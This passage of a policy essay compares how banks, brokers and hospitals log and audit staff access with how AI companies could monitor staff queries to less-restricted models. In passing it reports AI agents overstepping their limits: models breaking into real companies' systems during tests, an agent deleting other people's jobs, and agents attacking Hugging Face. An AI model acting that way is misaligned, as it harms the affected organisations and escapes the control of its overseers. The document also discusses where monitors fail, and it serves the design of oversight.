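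The exercise examined the behaviour of agents, and none of its seven questions was about whether an employee had done anything wrong. It is therefore a precedent for showing raw records to outsiders, but not for showing them a named person's queries.

In August 2026 the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) published a letter from 22 members of Congress asking Anthropic to publicly release the logs from three incidents in which its models had broken into real companies' systems during tests. The members also asked for the prompts, the models' reasoning or a detailed description of it, and the logging practices of Irregular, the outside firm that ran the tests. Anthropic replied without releasing the logs.

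Casar wrote again in September, after Anthropic claimed that the safeguards on its public models would have prevented the incidents. He objected that nobody outside the company could evaluate this claim without the logs, and he is right. But publishing the logs in full might reveal how the attacks worked and what the models found in the victims' systems. Congressional staff or METR could instead read them in confidence and publish their conclusions, and Casar has asked Anthropic to publish METR's findings in full. A letter from individual members of Congress can't force Anthropic to agree, but a committee can issue a subpoena.

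### Whether staff can learn who looked

An employee may want to know who has been reading their records. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered a similar request in *Pankki S* (2023). J.M., an employee and customer of a Finnish bank, learned in 2014 that other staff had looked at his customer data several times at the end of 2013. In 2018, after the bank had dismissed him, he asked it who had looked, when and why.

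The bank explained why staff had opened J.M.'s data but refused to name them. J.M. had advised a customer who was owed money by someone with J.M.'s surname. The bank's internal auditors wanted to know whether J.M. was the debtor, which might have meant a conflict of interest, and the checks cleared him. Everyone who had opened his data had given internal audit a statement of their reasons.

The court ruled that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gave J.M. a right to the dates and purposes of the searches, but no general right to the names of the staff who made them. The dates and purposes let people check whether the stated purpose fits how often and how intensively staff looked. A company must disclose the names only if they are essential for the person to exercise their GDPR rights, and it must take account of the staff's rights. Anyone dissatisfied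 with the answer can complain to the data protection regulator, which can demand the information from the company.

It made no difference that J.M. was an employee as well as a customer. So an engineer at an AI company that is subject to the GDPR could probably ask when and why reviewers had opened his or her logged queries. The company could answer easily if it recorded each visit to the log with a case number, but otherwise it would have to reconstruct the visits from memory.

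The ruling assumed that the bank's staff had acted on its instructions, and J.M. had not claimed otherwise. If a reviewer looked up an engineer who was a former partner out of curiosity, the engineer would have a better argument that the reviewer's name was essential. The judgment also concerned people opening a file. Automated scanning is processing under the GDPR too, but the court did not have to decide how much detail a company owes an employee whose queries a monitor scans every day.

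Answering an access request promptly could warn someone who is still under investigation. The GDPR allows member states to limit the right of access through legislation, but the court saw no sign that any such law covered the bank. An AI company would have to check whether such a law covers its own investigations before it refused or delayed an answer.

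## How banks and brokers supervise traders

The Finnish bank could tell J.M. why its staff had opened his data because all of them had given internal audit a reason. Financial firms are used to keeping such records. Their traders handle confidential information and other people's money, so the law makes firms store what traders write, check what they buy and sell, and report suspicious trades to a regulator. AI companies mostly decide for themselves what to store, check and report. Finance has had compulsory rules long enough to show what they achieve and where they fail.

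### What US brokers must keep

The main US record-keeping rule for brokers is Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the share and bond markets. It requires brokers to keep every business message they receive and a copy of every one they send, including messages between their own staff. The text appears in *SEA Rule 17a-4 and Related Interpretations* (2025) from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that polices brokers under the SEC's oversight. The table gives the minimum period for some of the records brokers must keep, and for one that EU firms must keep.

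| Record | Minimum period |
|---|---|
| Core books, such as the daily record of trades | Six years |
| Business messages, including internal ones | Three years |
| Manuals on how the firm supervises its staff | Three years after the firm stops using them |
| Reports that check customer accounts for unusual activity | 18 months, unless the firm can produce them again on request |
| Reasons for reporting or not reporting a suspicious trade (EU) | Five years |

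A three-year retention period is about 36 times as long as the 30 days in the Future of Life Institute's survey option on logging. It would be long enough to catch an employee whose theft of research comes to light only when a competitor publishes it two years later.

Until 2022, brokers had to store electronic records in a form that nobody could rewrite or erase. A final SEC rule, published on 3 November that year (Federal Register, 2022), kept that method as one option and added another. Under the new option, a firm may use a system that allows changes if it keeps a complete, time-stamped audit trail. The trail must include every modification and deletion, when it happened and, where applicable, who made it, and the firm must be able to re-create the original record.

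The second option is easier to fit into ordinary software, but it doesn't let a firm permanently delete anything early. The rule also doesn't specify a method, such as a hash chain, so the strength of the trail depends on how well the firm builds it.

The SEC also wants a person it can hold responsible for producing a broker's electronic records. The broker must be ready to give them to regulators immediately, and either a senior executive or an unaffiliated outsider with access to the records must sign an undertaking to supply them if the firm doesn't. The broker remains responsible for its records if it hires another company to store them, and must keep them for the full required period even if it leaves the business. Members of Congress had no signed undertaking of this kind to rely on when they asked Anthropic for the logs of its three incidents.

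### Who has to read them

Stored messages are of little use unless somebody reads some of them. Under FINRA's *3110. Supervision*, as amended up to November 2020, a broker must assign every registered person to a registered supervisor. Registration works as a personal licence that people generally need to deal in securities for a firm. FINRA's guidance page *Supervision* adds that a firm's written procedures should describe the specific individuals responsible for each review.

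Supervisors may not check their own work, report to the people they check, or depend on those people for their pay or job. Firms must also guard against less formal conflicts, including those caused by a trader bringing in a lot of revenue. A manager who quietly lets an engineer off in the middle of a product launch has a similar conflict.

FINRA allows an exception where a firm can't separate the roles, and expects it to arise mainly in one-person firms and among the most senior executives. The firm must document why it can't separate them and how the supervision still works. Finance therefore hasn't solved the problem of who supervises the chief executive, but examiners can read the firm's explanation.

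Brokers can review a sample of messages, concentrating on the areas with the greatest risk, and FINRA sets no minimum sampling rate. A registered supervisor can delegate the reading but remains responsible for the review. The firm must record who reviewed which message, when, and what it did about any serious problem. FINRA says that "merely opening a communication is not sufficient review."

AI companies could easily copy that last requirement. If each dismissed alert is logged with a name, a date and a reason, a later reviewer can find every alert that a particular person closed on a particular day.

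### One alert, from software to regulator

The EU rules concentrate on trades. Article 16 of the Market Abuse Regulation (*Regulation (EU) No 596/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2014) requires anyone who arranges or executes trades professionally to detect and report suspected insider dealing and market manipulation. Insider dealing means trading on confidential information that would move a price, and manipulation means misleading others about a price or the demand behind it. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/957* (2016) requires a firm's system to be able to analyse every order, including cancelled ones, so an EU bank could not monitor only 0.02% of its trades, the rate Anthropic uses for some internal traffic.

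Suppose a trader at a bank in Paris buys 50,000 shares in a small drug company on a Monday. On Wednesday a larger company announces a takeover, and the price jumps by 35%. That night the bank's software flags the purchase because it was made in the ten days before a jump of more than 20% and was at least five times the trader's usual size. A keyword search has also found the phrase "not on email" in the trader's chat with a friend at a law firm. Neither match proves much. Traders sometimes buy before a takeover by luck, and people sometimes write "not on email" for innocent reasons, such as planning a surprise party.

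An analyst opens both alerts the next morning. The Commission's reporting template suggests what to check, such as how the order's size compares with the trader's average over the past 12 months, and whether the trader has dealt in this company before or has any connection with it. The analyst also checks who wanted the shares. If a pension fund had ordered them the previous week, along with shares in 40 other drug companies, the analyst would probably close the alert and record why.

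The bank must keep that explanation for five years. The Commission expects firms to use closed cases to improve their software and to notice repeated behaviour that looks innocent when each trade is viewed alone. The same practice would help an AI company notice a contractor who holds thirty short conversations in a month, each of which looks innocent by itself.

In the Paris case there was no client. The trader had never bought the company's shares, and the takeover announcement names the friend's law firm as an adviser to the buyer. The analyst passes the file to a compliance officer, who has to decide, on facts and not speculation, whether the suspicion is reasonable. (The EU rules require trained staff and human analysis, but each bank decides how to divide the work between analyst and officer.)

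The officer concludes that it is, and must send the regulator a suspicious transaction and order report without delay. The officer may not hold it back to add more trades. The report gives the trader's name, date of birth, address, job and account numbers, describes the order, and explains the suspicion, with the messages attached. Nobody may tell the trader about the report, or tell colleagues who don't need to know. The officer can't ask the trader for a missing detail if the question would reveal the report.

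Asking employees what their queries were for would also warn the few who are guilty. An AI company could follow the EU approach and ask about unexplained alerts only until a reviewer has a reasonable suspicion.

The regulator that receives the report must immediately pass it to the regulators of the markets involved. If another firm handled the same order, that firm has to decide for itself whether to report it. Several organisations may therefore examine one suspicious purchase independently. By contrast, usually only the company that owns an AI model can examine a staff query to it.

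In the US, brokers must promptly investigate suspicious trades, including trades in the accounts of their employees and the employees' spouses and dependent children. Firms that do investment banking send FINRA a list of their internal investigations every quarter. If they find a violation, they must report the result and any disciplinary action within five business days after the investigation ends. Because the quarterly list includes investigations that cleared the trader, FINRA can notice a firm that never finds a violation.

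The share of alerts that turn out to be false is much harder to establish. Neither FINRA's rule nor the EU regulation sets an acceptable rate or requires firms to publish theirs. The Commission clearly expects many false alarms, because it tells firms not to report everything that triggers an alert. Regulators can ask for the written analyses, so they could calculate a rate for any one firm, but an AI company has no legal benchmark to copy. Anthropic has published the share of internal traffic its monitors flag, which is more than either set of rules requires a bank to disclose on this point. When misconduct is rare, even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms, whether at a bank or an AI company.

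### Messages on private phones

A bank can search only the messages it has. On 17 December 2021 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC, 2021), which regulates US futures and other derivatives, ordered three JPMorgan companies to pay $75 million on charges of failing to keep and produce required records and failing to supervise their business diligently. The bank admitted that employees had done business by text and WhatsApp on their personal devices. The regulator did not have to prove that the messages hid a fraud, because failing to keep the records was itself an offence.

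In December 2021 the SEC fined JPMorgan's brokerage $125 million for failing to keep records of staff's work messages. In September 2022 it announced settlements with 16 more firms, which agreed to pay more than $1.1 billion in total, and in January 2025 another twelve firms agreed to pay more than $63 million. Two SEC commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, had publicly questioned the enforcement campaign in 2024, and Uyeda became acting chairman a week after the January settlements. The rule had not changed, but the penalty for breaking it depends partly on who runs the SEC.

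These cases suggest that people may avoid monitoring they find inconvenient. Bank staff knew that their employer archived office messages, and many of them simply used another app, most likely because clients preferred it. AI staff could similarly take their work to a public chatbot on a personal account. This would hide embarrassing questions from their employer, and it might send confidential code to a competitor.

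AI companies can record staff use of less-restricted models more easily than banks can record traders' conversations. Traders can discuss a deal on any phone, but engineers can query an unreleased model only where the company runs it, so the company can record their queries there without monitoring anyone's phone. The main exception is researchers who load the weights with their own code, and there are far fewer of them than bankers who use WhatsApp.

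### The orders JPMorgan did not monitor

In 2021, while connecting its systems to a new exchange, JPMorgan discovered that its surveillance software had been receiving incomplete data from several others because the bank had failed to configure some of its data feeds. The CFTC (2024) found that the software had missed billions of order messages on one US exchange alone between 2014 and 2021. According to the bank, most of these came from three algorithmic trading firms that used its access to the exchange.

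JPMorgan had a check that should have caught the gap. Every quarter, it compared some of the data in its surveillance systems with the original records to make sure nothing was missing. But it left out feeds that came directly from exchanges because it wrongly assumed that an exchange was a "golden source" and needed no testing. Surveillance software that receives no orders produces no alerts, so missing data can look the same as good conduct. Anthropic's classifiers raised no alerts about its contractors for eleven months for a similar reason.

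Three regulators fined JPMorgan in 2024 for failing to monitor trading adequately. On 14 March the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2024), which supervises national banks, fined it $250 million for failing to monitor billions of instances of trading on at least 30 venues worldwide. The same day, the Federal Reserve Board (2024) fined it about $98.2 million for inadequate monitoring between 2014 and 2023. The CFTC fined it $200 million on 23 May but let it offset $100 million against the earlier penalties, bringing the total to about $448 million.

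JPMorgan admitted the CFTC's findings on the extent and causes of the gaps. It neither admitted nor denied the problems described in the OCC's *Consent Order*, which go back to at least 2019. Twelve of the bank's directors signed that order, including the chief executive, James Dimon. The OCC required an independent assessment of the surveillance programme and a "lookback", and kept the right to fine the bank again over the results of the lookback. It also made the bank ask before it started trading on new venues.

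JPMorgan's lawyers at Davis Polk emphasise in *JPMorgan resolves trade surveillance matter with the CFTC for $100 million* that the bank found the problem, promptly told its regulators and then uncovered further gaps through its own review. The CFTC agrees that the bank made the discovery. This is to the bank's credit, but JPMorgan, one of the most closely supervised companies in the world, had overlooked the gap for about seven years, and the CFTC does not mention any examiner noticing it either.

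*Statement of Commissioner Kristin N. Johnson on Settlement Agreement Resolving Enforcement Action* (Johnson, 2024) gives a further reason to doubt that fines are enough. In 2020 JPMorgan agreed to pay $920 million over manipulation and "spoofing" (placing orders one intends to cancel in order to mislead other traders), and promised better surveillance as part of the settlement. Johnson, then a CFTC commissioner, wrote that the improvements had failed. She also warned firms that relying on an outside supplier is no defence when its system doesn't work. The same would apply to an AI company that buys its logging software.

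Bloomberg Law's *JPMorgan Released From OCC Order Over Trading Surveillance Gaps* (2026) reports that the OCC ended its order on 30 March 2026 without elaborating on the reason. JPMorgan had told the CFTC that it closed all the gaps by 2023. That may well be why the order ended, but no independent assessment of JPMorgan's claim is public.

JPMorgan's mistake was to exempt the source it trusted most from testing. At an AI company, that source would probably be the gateway, which looks like the only complete record of staff queries. For every model and route, including those everyone assumes are fine, someone should regularly compare the gateway's records with a count made elsewhere.

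### What AI companies could borrow

The named supervisor is the easiest part to copy. A company could assign each person with access to a helpful-only model a specific reviewer who does not work for that person and must record each decision. This requires no new law and little money. It would also correct a weakness in Anthropic's arrangement, where the researchers who read transcripts study how models behave and aren't responsible for checking on colleagues.

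Making retention compulsory requires a law, or at least a binding commitment. In July 2025 xAI claimed to log all internal use, but it did not repeat the claim in November. Brokers can't change their position like this because they are required to keep records. Three years is a reasonable starting point for keeping the basic record of who used which model and when, but it is harder to justify for the full text of every conversation.

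Licensing makes it hard for a trader who lost a job for misconduct to start afresh at another firm. Within 60 days of applying to register a recruit who has been registered before, a broker must review the latest termination form, which the previous employer filed when the recruit left, or show that it made a reasonable effort to do so. By contrast, an engineer who leaves one AI company after misusing a model could join another without the new employer finding out.

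I doubt licensing everyone who works on AI would be worth the trouble, because there is no agreed set of rules to test them on. It would also be unfair to give people a permanent record solely because of an alert that nobody could explain. A narrower scheme might cover only those with access to models that will help with weapons or hacking, and give them a right to contest what a former employer has written about them.

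An outside regulator is the hardest part of this system to replace with voluntary measures. Financial regulators can ask for records without first proving that something went wrong, and they can fine a firm for not having them. Without such a regulator, a company that finds a gap in its logs may face no fine and may not report it.

Fines could also make companies less keen to look for gaps. JPMorgan reported its own gaps and still paid $448 million. Anthropic published its gaps voluntarily, and it might have written a shorter report if each admission had led to a fine. An AI regulator could reduce this problem by fining companies much less for gaps they find and report quickly than for gaps that somebody else finds first.

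### What a trade has that a query lacks

Reviewers have less evidence about a query to an AI model than about a trade. The Paris trader's purchase had a price, so the bank could calculate the profit to the euro, and a market event two days later made the purchase look suspicious. A query has no price or profit, and usually no later event makes it look suspicious. If an engineer asks an unreleased model how to get past a hospital's defences, the reviewer has only the wording of the query and whatever the company knows about the engineer's work.

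Whoever sold the trader the shares also has a record of the sale and, if the price jumps, a motive to complain. When an employee asks a model for help with a weapon, there is no counterparty to complain to the compliance department.

Most important, the exchange keeps its own history of every order. JPMorgan could discover that its monitoring was incomplete, then go back and review trades it had never examined, because the information still existed outside its surveillance system. Anthropic could not do the same for the agent that deleted other people's jobs, because nobody had recorded what it did. A missing staff query normally has no second copy, so it is more important for logging to work the first time than it is for trade surveillance.

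An AI company can make a partial substitute. Its model servers can count the requests they answer, and a team separate from the one that runs the log could compare the two totals every day. If the servers answered 1,000,400 requests and the log holds 1,000,000, then 400 are missing, although the comparison won't show what those requests contained. The company still controls both numbers, whereas a bank doesn't control the exchange's records. Sending each day's server total to an outside auditor would make it harder for the company to change the numbers later so that they match.

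Some misuse leaves traces outside the AI company. An agent that attacks another company's computers may appear in that company's logs, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. An employee who uses an unreleased model to trade shares has to place the order through a broker, which must monitor it like any other. But the broker's software would probably flag the employee only if the trades came suspiciously soon before news, and trading on clever analysis of public information is not insider dealing. The broker would see that the customer traded unusually well, but only the AI company could find out that the model was the reason.

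## How hospitals audit access to patient records

Like AI companies, hospitals have trouble telling proper use from misuse. A nurse who reads a neighbour's test results out of curiosity opens the same screens as a nurse who is treating the neighbour, and the misuse produces no profit or price movement that would reveal it. Only the reason for looking differs, so hospitals have had to find ways to record or infer that reason.

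### Why hospitals let so many staff in

Hospitals usually let many more people open patient records than have a reason to, keep a log, and look for misuse afterwards. At one hospital, described in *Continuance compliance of privacy policy of electronic medical records*, about 2,900 of 3,511 employees could open electronic records. Fabbri and LeFevre (2011) explain in *Explanation-Based Auditing* that hospitals rarely restrict access more tightly because it is hard to write down in advance who should see which file. Medical students and doctors in training may change departments as often as once a week, and an out-of-date rule could lock a doctor out while a patient needs treatment.

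Searching that log is hard. At the University of Michigan Health System, where Fabbri and LeFevre did their research, it grew by about 4.5 million entries in one week, as some 12,000 users opened the records of 124,000 patients. Each entry held the time, the user, the patient and a code for the action. In 2011 hospitals had few tools for searching so much data. They mostly investigated after complaints or monitored the records of famous patients, such as Britney Spears, whose record hospital employees had wrongly opened in 2008.

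AI companies have a weaker case than hospitals for open access, at least to their less-restricted models. Wrongly refusing a clinician a patient's record could kill someone, whereas wrongly refusing a researcher a helpful-only model delays an experiment by a day. AI companies can therefore require approval first. Checking only after access is also riskier for them, because one answer could help someone build a weapon that harms many people, while a hospital employee who snoops usually harms one patient at a time.

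### Breaking the glass

Hospitals restrict some files more tightly, such as those of psychiatric patients, celebrities or their own employees. A clinician who needs one of these files in an emergency can override the restriction. Hospitals call this "breaking the glass", after fire alarms, which anyone can set off but not without being noticed.

Suppose an unconscious man arrives in an emergency department at 3 a.m., and his psychiatric notes are restricted to his own clinic. The doctor on duty looks him up and sees a warning. She overrides it, typing "suspected overdose, need his medicines", and the file opens at once. The system logs her name, the time and the reason, and alerts the hospital's privacy office. The next day a reviewer confirms that the man was in the department and that the doctor was on shift, then closes the case.

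The details of emergency access vary between hospitals. Accountable's *45 CFR 164.312 Explained*, a guide from a seller of compliance software, recommends a second person's approval where feasible, a time limit on the access, and a later review of whether it was necessary. The US Code of Federal Regulations (2009) is much less specific. It requires a procedure for obtaining records in an emergency, but that provision does not mention a typed reason or a review.

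Breaking the glass works only if clinicians rarely need to do it. If a hospital restricts too many files, clinicians will override the block several times a shift, typing "patient care" each time, and reviewers will have to read hundreds of identical reasons.

An AI company could use the same arrangement for its safeguards. An engineer responding to a network break-in at night may need a model that will analyse malicious code without refusing. The company could let the engineer switch off the cyber classifiers for two hours after giving a reason, and review every such use the next morning. That would be safer than a standing exemption that somebody has to remember to cancel. But few staff queries are this urgent. A researcher who wants to test a model's knowledge of viruses next week has time to ask for approval, and it is hard to think of an emergency in which one person alone should be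 able to switch off the safeguards against biological weapons.

### What US law requires

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) is the main US law on the privacy of health records. Its Security Rule, which the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) adopted in 2003, requires hospitals, insurers and the companies that handle records for them to protect electronic health information. They must have mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in the systems holding it (section 164.312(b)), and must regularly review records of that activity, such as audit logs (section 164.308(a)(1)(ii)(D)). They must also give each user a unique name or number. This rules out shared logins, which would also hide which staff member sent a query to an AI model.

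US hospitals therefore have a legal duty to log access to patient records, review the logs and attribute access to individual users, which AI companies mostly do by choice for queries to their models. The duty is vague, however. The Security Rule does not specify which events to log or what to retain, as the compliance guide *HIPAA Audit Controls Standard (45 CFR 164.312(b))* notes, and it sets no sampling rate for the review. A hospital that scans every access and one that reads a few dozen entries a month could both argue that they comply.

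HHS's Office for Civil Rights enforces the rules, and it has penalised hospitals for snooping by their staff. In 2011 UCLA Health System agreed to pay $865,500 after complaints that employees had read celebrity patients' records without good reason. In 2023 Yakima Valley Memorial Hospital, in Washington State, agreed to pay $240,000 over allegations that 23 security guards in its emergency department had used their logins to read the records of 419 people. In both cases the hospital paid, rather than the staff who had read the records. The guards probably needed very little from patients' notes to do their jobs, so limiting their access might have protected those patients better than reviewing the logs more closely.

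HHS proposed stricter rules on 27 December 2024, according to its notice *HIPAA Security Rule NPRM*. The law firm Clark Hill's *HIPAA Security Rule Update Delayed Until 2027* explains that the proposal would abolish the distinction between "required" measures and "addressable" ones, which an organisation may replace or leave out if it documents why. Encryption is currently an addressable measure.

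The proposal drew more than 4,700 comments. Most of the industry agreed that the rule needed updating, according to the EHR Association's *The Security Snooze Button* (2026), but many objected to the cost and to a 180-day deadline for nearly everything. HHS estimated that the proposed annual compliance audit would take two hours, which is hard to believe for a whole hospital. The association, which represents makers of electronic record systems, calculated that the whole proposal would take a single developer more than 12,700 hours, though its members have an interest in a high figure because they would have to do the work.

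HHS had aimed to finish its update to the Security Rule by May 2026, but has moved the target to July 2027 and reclassified the work as a long-term action. Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) predicts that HHS will adopt only some of the proposals, probably the less controversial ones. In November 2026 HHS overhauled the separate Privacy Rule, which governs who may use and share health information. The National Law Review's *United States Department of Health and Human Services Finalizes Major HIPAA Privacy Rule Overhaul* (2026) confirms that the Security Rule is unchanged and the proposal still pending. Hospitals therefore still log access under rules that have barely changed since 2003. Detailed logging rules for AI companies will probably go out of date too, because the companies' systems change far faster than a hospital's, so drafters should plan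 to revise them.

### Letting patients see who looked

Patients can help check access logs because they often know who has no legitimate reason to read their file. US patients can request a list of certain disclosures of their information, but it covers only disclosures to people outside the organisation and omits those for treatment, payment and routine operations. It would not show snooping by a colleague or neighbour who works at the hospital.

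When HHS asked about a fuller list in 2010, most of the organisations that replied saw little benefit in it. More than 90 had received fewer than 20 requests for the existing list since 2003. But some reported that patients had withdrawn their requests on learning that the list would not show improper access by staff, so low demand for it doesn't prove that patients would ignore one that did.

HHS proposed a better accounting of disclosures for patients in the Federal Register (2011). Congress had told it in 2009 to add disclosures made for treatment, payment and operations through electronic records. HHS went further and proposed giving patients an "access report" naming everyone who had opened their electronic information, inside or outside the organisation. It reasoned that listing everything might be less work, because most systems could not distinguish internal access from external disclosure.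 It also believed that the Security Rule already required hospitals to keep the necessary logs.

The proposed access report would have shown who opened a patient's record but not why, as Greene and Williams (2011) noted in *Accounting of Disclosures Under HIPAA*. A patient might recognise the family doctor's name but not the name of the radiologist who had read an X-ray, and could not tell the radiologist from a snooper. Industry groups, including the American Hospital Association, pressed HHS to remove or rewrite the requirement, according to Hunton's *HHS Pressured to Drop Access Report Provision in Proposed Rule*.

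In its *Request for Information on Modifying HIPAA Rules To Improve Coordinated Care* (2018), HHS announced that it intended to withdraw the access report proposal. Commenters had overwhelmingly opposed the report. Many said their record systems could not produce one without prohibitively expensive changes, and some said patients would not find it useful. HHS came to agree that the report would burden hospitals without giving patients meaningful information.

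Hospitals may well have been right about the expense, since one hospital can have many systems with separate logs. But their objection implies that the logs were poorly suited to answering a simple question about one patient. An AI company should make sure that it can search its own logs by person before, for instance, an employee asks who has read their queries. The EU's highest court took the opposite approach from HHS on what to tell such a person. In *Pankki S*, it granted access to the date and purpose of each access, but usually not the names of the people who looked.

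### When the hospital cannot say who looked

The European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *I v. Finland* (2008) shows how a poor access log can affect a patient. The case concerned an unnamed nurse who worked in the eye clinic of a public hospital from 1989 to 1994. She had been diagnosed with HIV and was also a patient at the hospital's infectious diseases clinic. Early in 1992 she began to suspect that her colleagues knew about her diagnosis. At the time, hospital staff had free access to the patient register, which contained diagnoses. After she told her doctor of her suspicion, the hospital limited access to each patient's records to the clinic treating them and registered her under a false name.

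In 1996, a woman whose contract a hospital had not renewed asked the county authorities to find out who had read her patient file there. The hospital could not tell, because its system kept only the five most recent viewings of a file, recorded the working unit rather than the person, and deleted even that once the file went back to the archives. The authorities concluded that they could not determine whether anyone had looked improperly, and told the hospital that its system should record every viewing. By March 1998 the hospital could identify anyone who opened a file.

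This was too late to help the nurse. She sued the health authority and lost because, although she had hired a private detective, she couldn't prove that anyone had read her record unlawfully. The appeal court found her account of her colleagues' hints and remarks credible but saw no firm evidence, and ordered her to pay the other side's legal costs of more than €5,000.

The European Court of Human Rights ruled unanimously in 2008 that Finland had violated a patient's right to respect for private life. The Finnish courts had asked her to prove something that only the hospital's records could have shown. She would have had a better chance if the hospital had restricted access to the staff treating her or logged everyone who opened her file. The judges considered it decisive that the hospital's system did not meet Finnish data protection law. They awarded her €8,000 for distress, €5,771.80 for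 the legal costs she had been ordered to reimburse, and €20,000 for her own costs.

The court never found that a colleague had read the nurse's file. The state lost because its hospital could not show who had read it, and because the law had required it to protect the data. The judgment binds states in how they protect private data, so it would not directly help an engineer accused of misusing a model, but its reasoning about proof is persuasive in that situation too. The employee at Anthropic whose agents deleted other people's jobs was in a similar position to the nurse, since only the company could have kept the record that would settle what happened. A company that fails to keep a log should not be able to use the missing record against its employee.

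The ruling is less helpful to hospitals that rely on checking access afterwards. Finland had argued that staff often need records too urgently for anyone to verify each request in advance. The court said logging would have helped the nurse in the Finnish courts, but it also insisted on practical measures to prevent unauthorised access, and it did not regard the right to sue for compensation as a substitute.

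### Explaining an access from other records

Even with a complete log, a hospital has to find the improper accesses in it. Requiring staff to type a reason for each access would burden people who open dozens of files a day. Fabbri and LeFevre noticed that a hospital's other databases usually already contain the reason.

Suppose the log shows that Dr Dave opened Alice's record on 3 January. The software starts with the patient in that entry, Alice, and looks for her elsewhere. It finds her in the appointments table, with an appointment that day. The appointment lists a doctor, Dave, who is also the user in the log entry. There is now an unbroken path from the patient to the user:

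patient in the log → appointment → doctor → user in the log

The software marks the access as explained and can produce a sentence Alice would understand: "Alice had an appointment with Dr Dave." If her only appointment had been with someone else, the path would not reach Dave, and the access would remain unexplained.

Such a path is a template because it can explain any number of accesses by any number of doctors. Administrators could write templates by hand, but few would know every legitimate reason for opening a file, so the software searches the database for paths that each explain at least 1% of the accesses it is analyzing. An administrator then approves the ones that make sense.

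Nurses were a problem for this method, because patients make appointments with doctors. Department lists didn't solve it, since doctors and nurses who worked together had different department codes. The software instead inferred who worked together from whose files they opened. For two employees u and v, it calculated

w(u, v) = Σ 1/nₚ²

where the sum runs over every patient p whose record both had opened, and nₚ is the number of people who had opened that record. A file that only the two of them opened adds 1/4 to their score, while one that twenty people opened adds 1/400. A clustering program then sorted people with high scores into groups. One of them plainly matched the hospital's cancer centre, and another its psychiatric service, including the medical students who were there that week. The software could then explain a nurse's access by the nurse's connection to a doctor who had the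 appointment.

Using these groups, learned from the first six days of the week, the method explained over 94% of accesses on the seventh. If that share held all week, up to 270,000 accesses would remain unexplained. Reviewing that many at a minute each would take more than 100 full-time staff, so a hospital would have to rank them or review a sample.

Most of the 94% were repeat accesses, which were easy to explain because the software counted a person's earlier access to the same file as the explanation. Basic templates, such as appointments with the same doctor, explained only about 11% of first accesses. When Fabbri and LeFevre added groups and the records of laboratory tests, medicines and X-rays, the share rose to about 73%. The staff whose accesses remained hardest to explain included anaesthetists and nurses who insert drips, because they work all over the hospital. Accesses by security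 and infrastructure teams at an AI company would probably be hard to explain for the same reason.

An access can have an explanation and still be improper. To test for false explanations, Fabbri and LeFevre made up a log that paired employees and patients at random, then checked how many of these fake accesses their templates would explain. At one setting, over 90% of the accesses that the templates explained were real. But real snoopers look up relatives and colleagues, not random patients, and the templates would explain a nurse's access to the record of a colleague being treated on the nurse's own ward.

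Later systems have looked for unusual behaviour instead. *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection* (2026) describes a 2014 system by Menon and colleagues that used what similar colleagues had opened to predict which records a person would open, and flagged departures from the pattern. It used old data from a single site and ignored the time of day. Fabbri and LeFevre argue that explaining individual accesses works better where most staff behave well and a few slip occasionally, and a reviewer can understand the lack of an appointment more easily than a high anomaly score.

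### Warning staff who snoop

Jiang, Culbertson and Bai (2022) tested the effect of same-night email warnings on staff caught snooping in patient records, in *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access* (*JAMA Network Open*). Between January and July 2018, the monitoring system at a large academic medical centre in the US flagged 444 medical staff who had opened the records of patients they were not treating, without permission. The researchers randomly chose 219 of them to receive an email that night. It told them that the centre had identified them as opening a record without a known work-related purpose, and that this was a privacy violation. The other 225 received no email.

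| | Warned | Not warned |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 219 | 225 |
| Employees who did it again | 4 (2%) | 90 (40%) |
| Further violations | 4 | 326 |

The centre disciplined nobody until the trial ended, then applied its usual policy to all 444 people. It later verified that every flagged access was a real violation, so false alarms don't explain the difference.

This is much better evidence of deterrence than the finding Charnock and colleagues cite, that employees perform better when they expect an audit. The effect is too large to plausibly be due to chance. But the trial covered one hospital over seven months, and the monitor could count only what it detected, so a warned employee who asked a friend to look instead would have appeared to stop. Culbertson worked for Protenus, a company that sells monitoring software to hospitals. The paper's description of its statistics mistakenly refers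 to a comparison of hospitals' Medicaid costs, and the paper describes the trial as nonrandomised although it says the researchers chose the recipients at random. Neither error affects the counts in the table.

In the group that heard nothing, 313 of the 326 further violations involved the same patient as the first, perhaps because the employee wanted to see how an illness was progressing. Software that accepts any repeat access as explained would have dismissed nearly all of these violations, leaving only the first access as a chance to catch the employee. A safer template would accept a repeat access only if the first one had its own explanation. AI companies should take the same care with a monitor that compares a person's queries with their past use, because months of undetected misuse would make the next query look normal.

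More than a quarter of the further violations came within ten days of the first, so a hospital that reviewed its log monthly would have missed the chance to prevent many of them. An AI company could easily send a similar message on the same day, telling an employee that a query to a helpful-only model matched none of their projects. The message would probably stop people who were curious or careless, but it is less likely to stop someone stealing research and would give that person a reason to hurry. The EU's ban on warning suspected insider traders is a better model for such cases.

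This trial would also be hard to repeat at an AI company. The medical centre let 90 people violate patients' privacy again to have a comparison group. A company could do that for minor breaches, such as using a model for personal errands, but not for queries about weapons.

### Could a research project stand in for an appointment?

Hospitals have two advantages in judging whether an access was proper that an AI company lacks by default. The first is the patient, who can notice a problem and complain. The Finnish nurse's case began with her own suspicions, not with anything in the hospital's log. A staff query to a model usually involves no such person, just as it has no counterparty, so a company can't do what hospitals long did and wait for complaints before reading its log.

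The other advantage is the care relationship, which marks an access as proper. An approved research project could do the same for a staff query, and the company could apply Fabbri and LeFevre's method almost directly:

person in the log → project membership → approved model → model in the log

Records other than projects might also help. The table lists examples that many AI companies probably already keep, along with the misuse that each would make look legitimate.

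| Existing record | Queries it could explain | Misuse it would excuse |
|---|---|---|
| Approved project that names a model | Project members' queries to that model | Unrelated queries to the same model |
| Red-teaming assignment with a topic and dates | Harmful requests on that topic | Keeping the answers for private use |
| Bug report assigned to an engineer | Agent tasks that open the affected code | Copying the code for a competitor |
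| On-call rota | Urgent use of restricted tools on that shift | Personal use on a quiet night |

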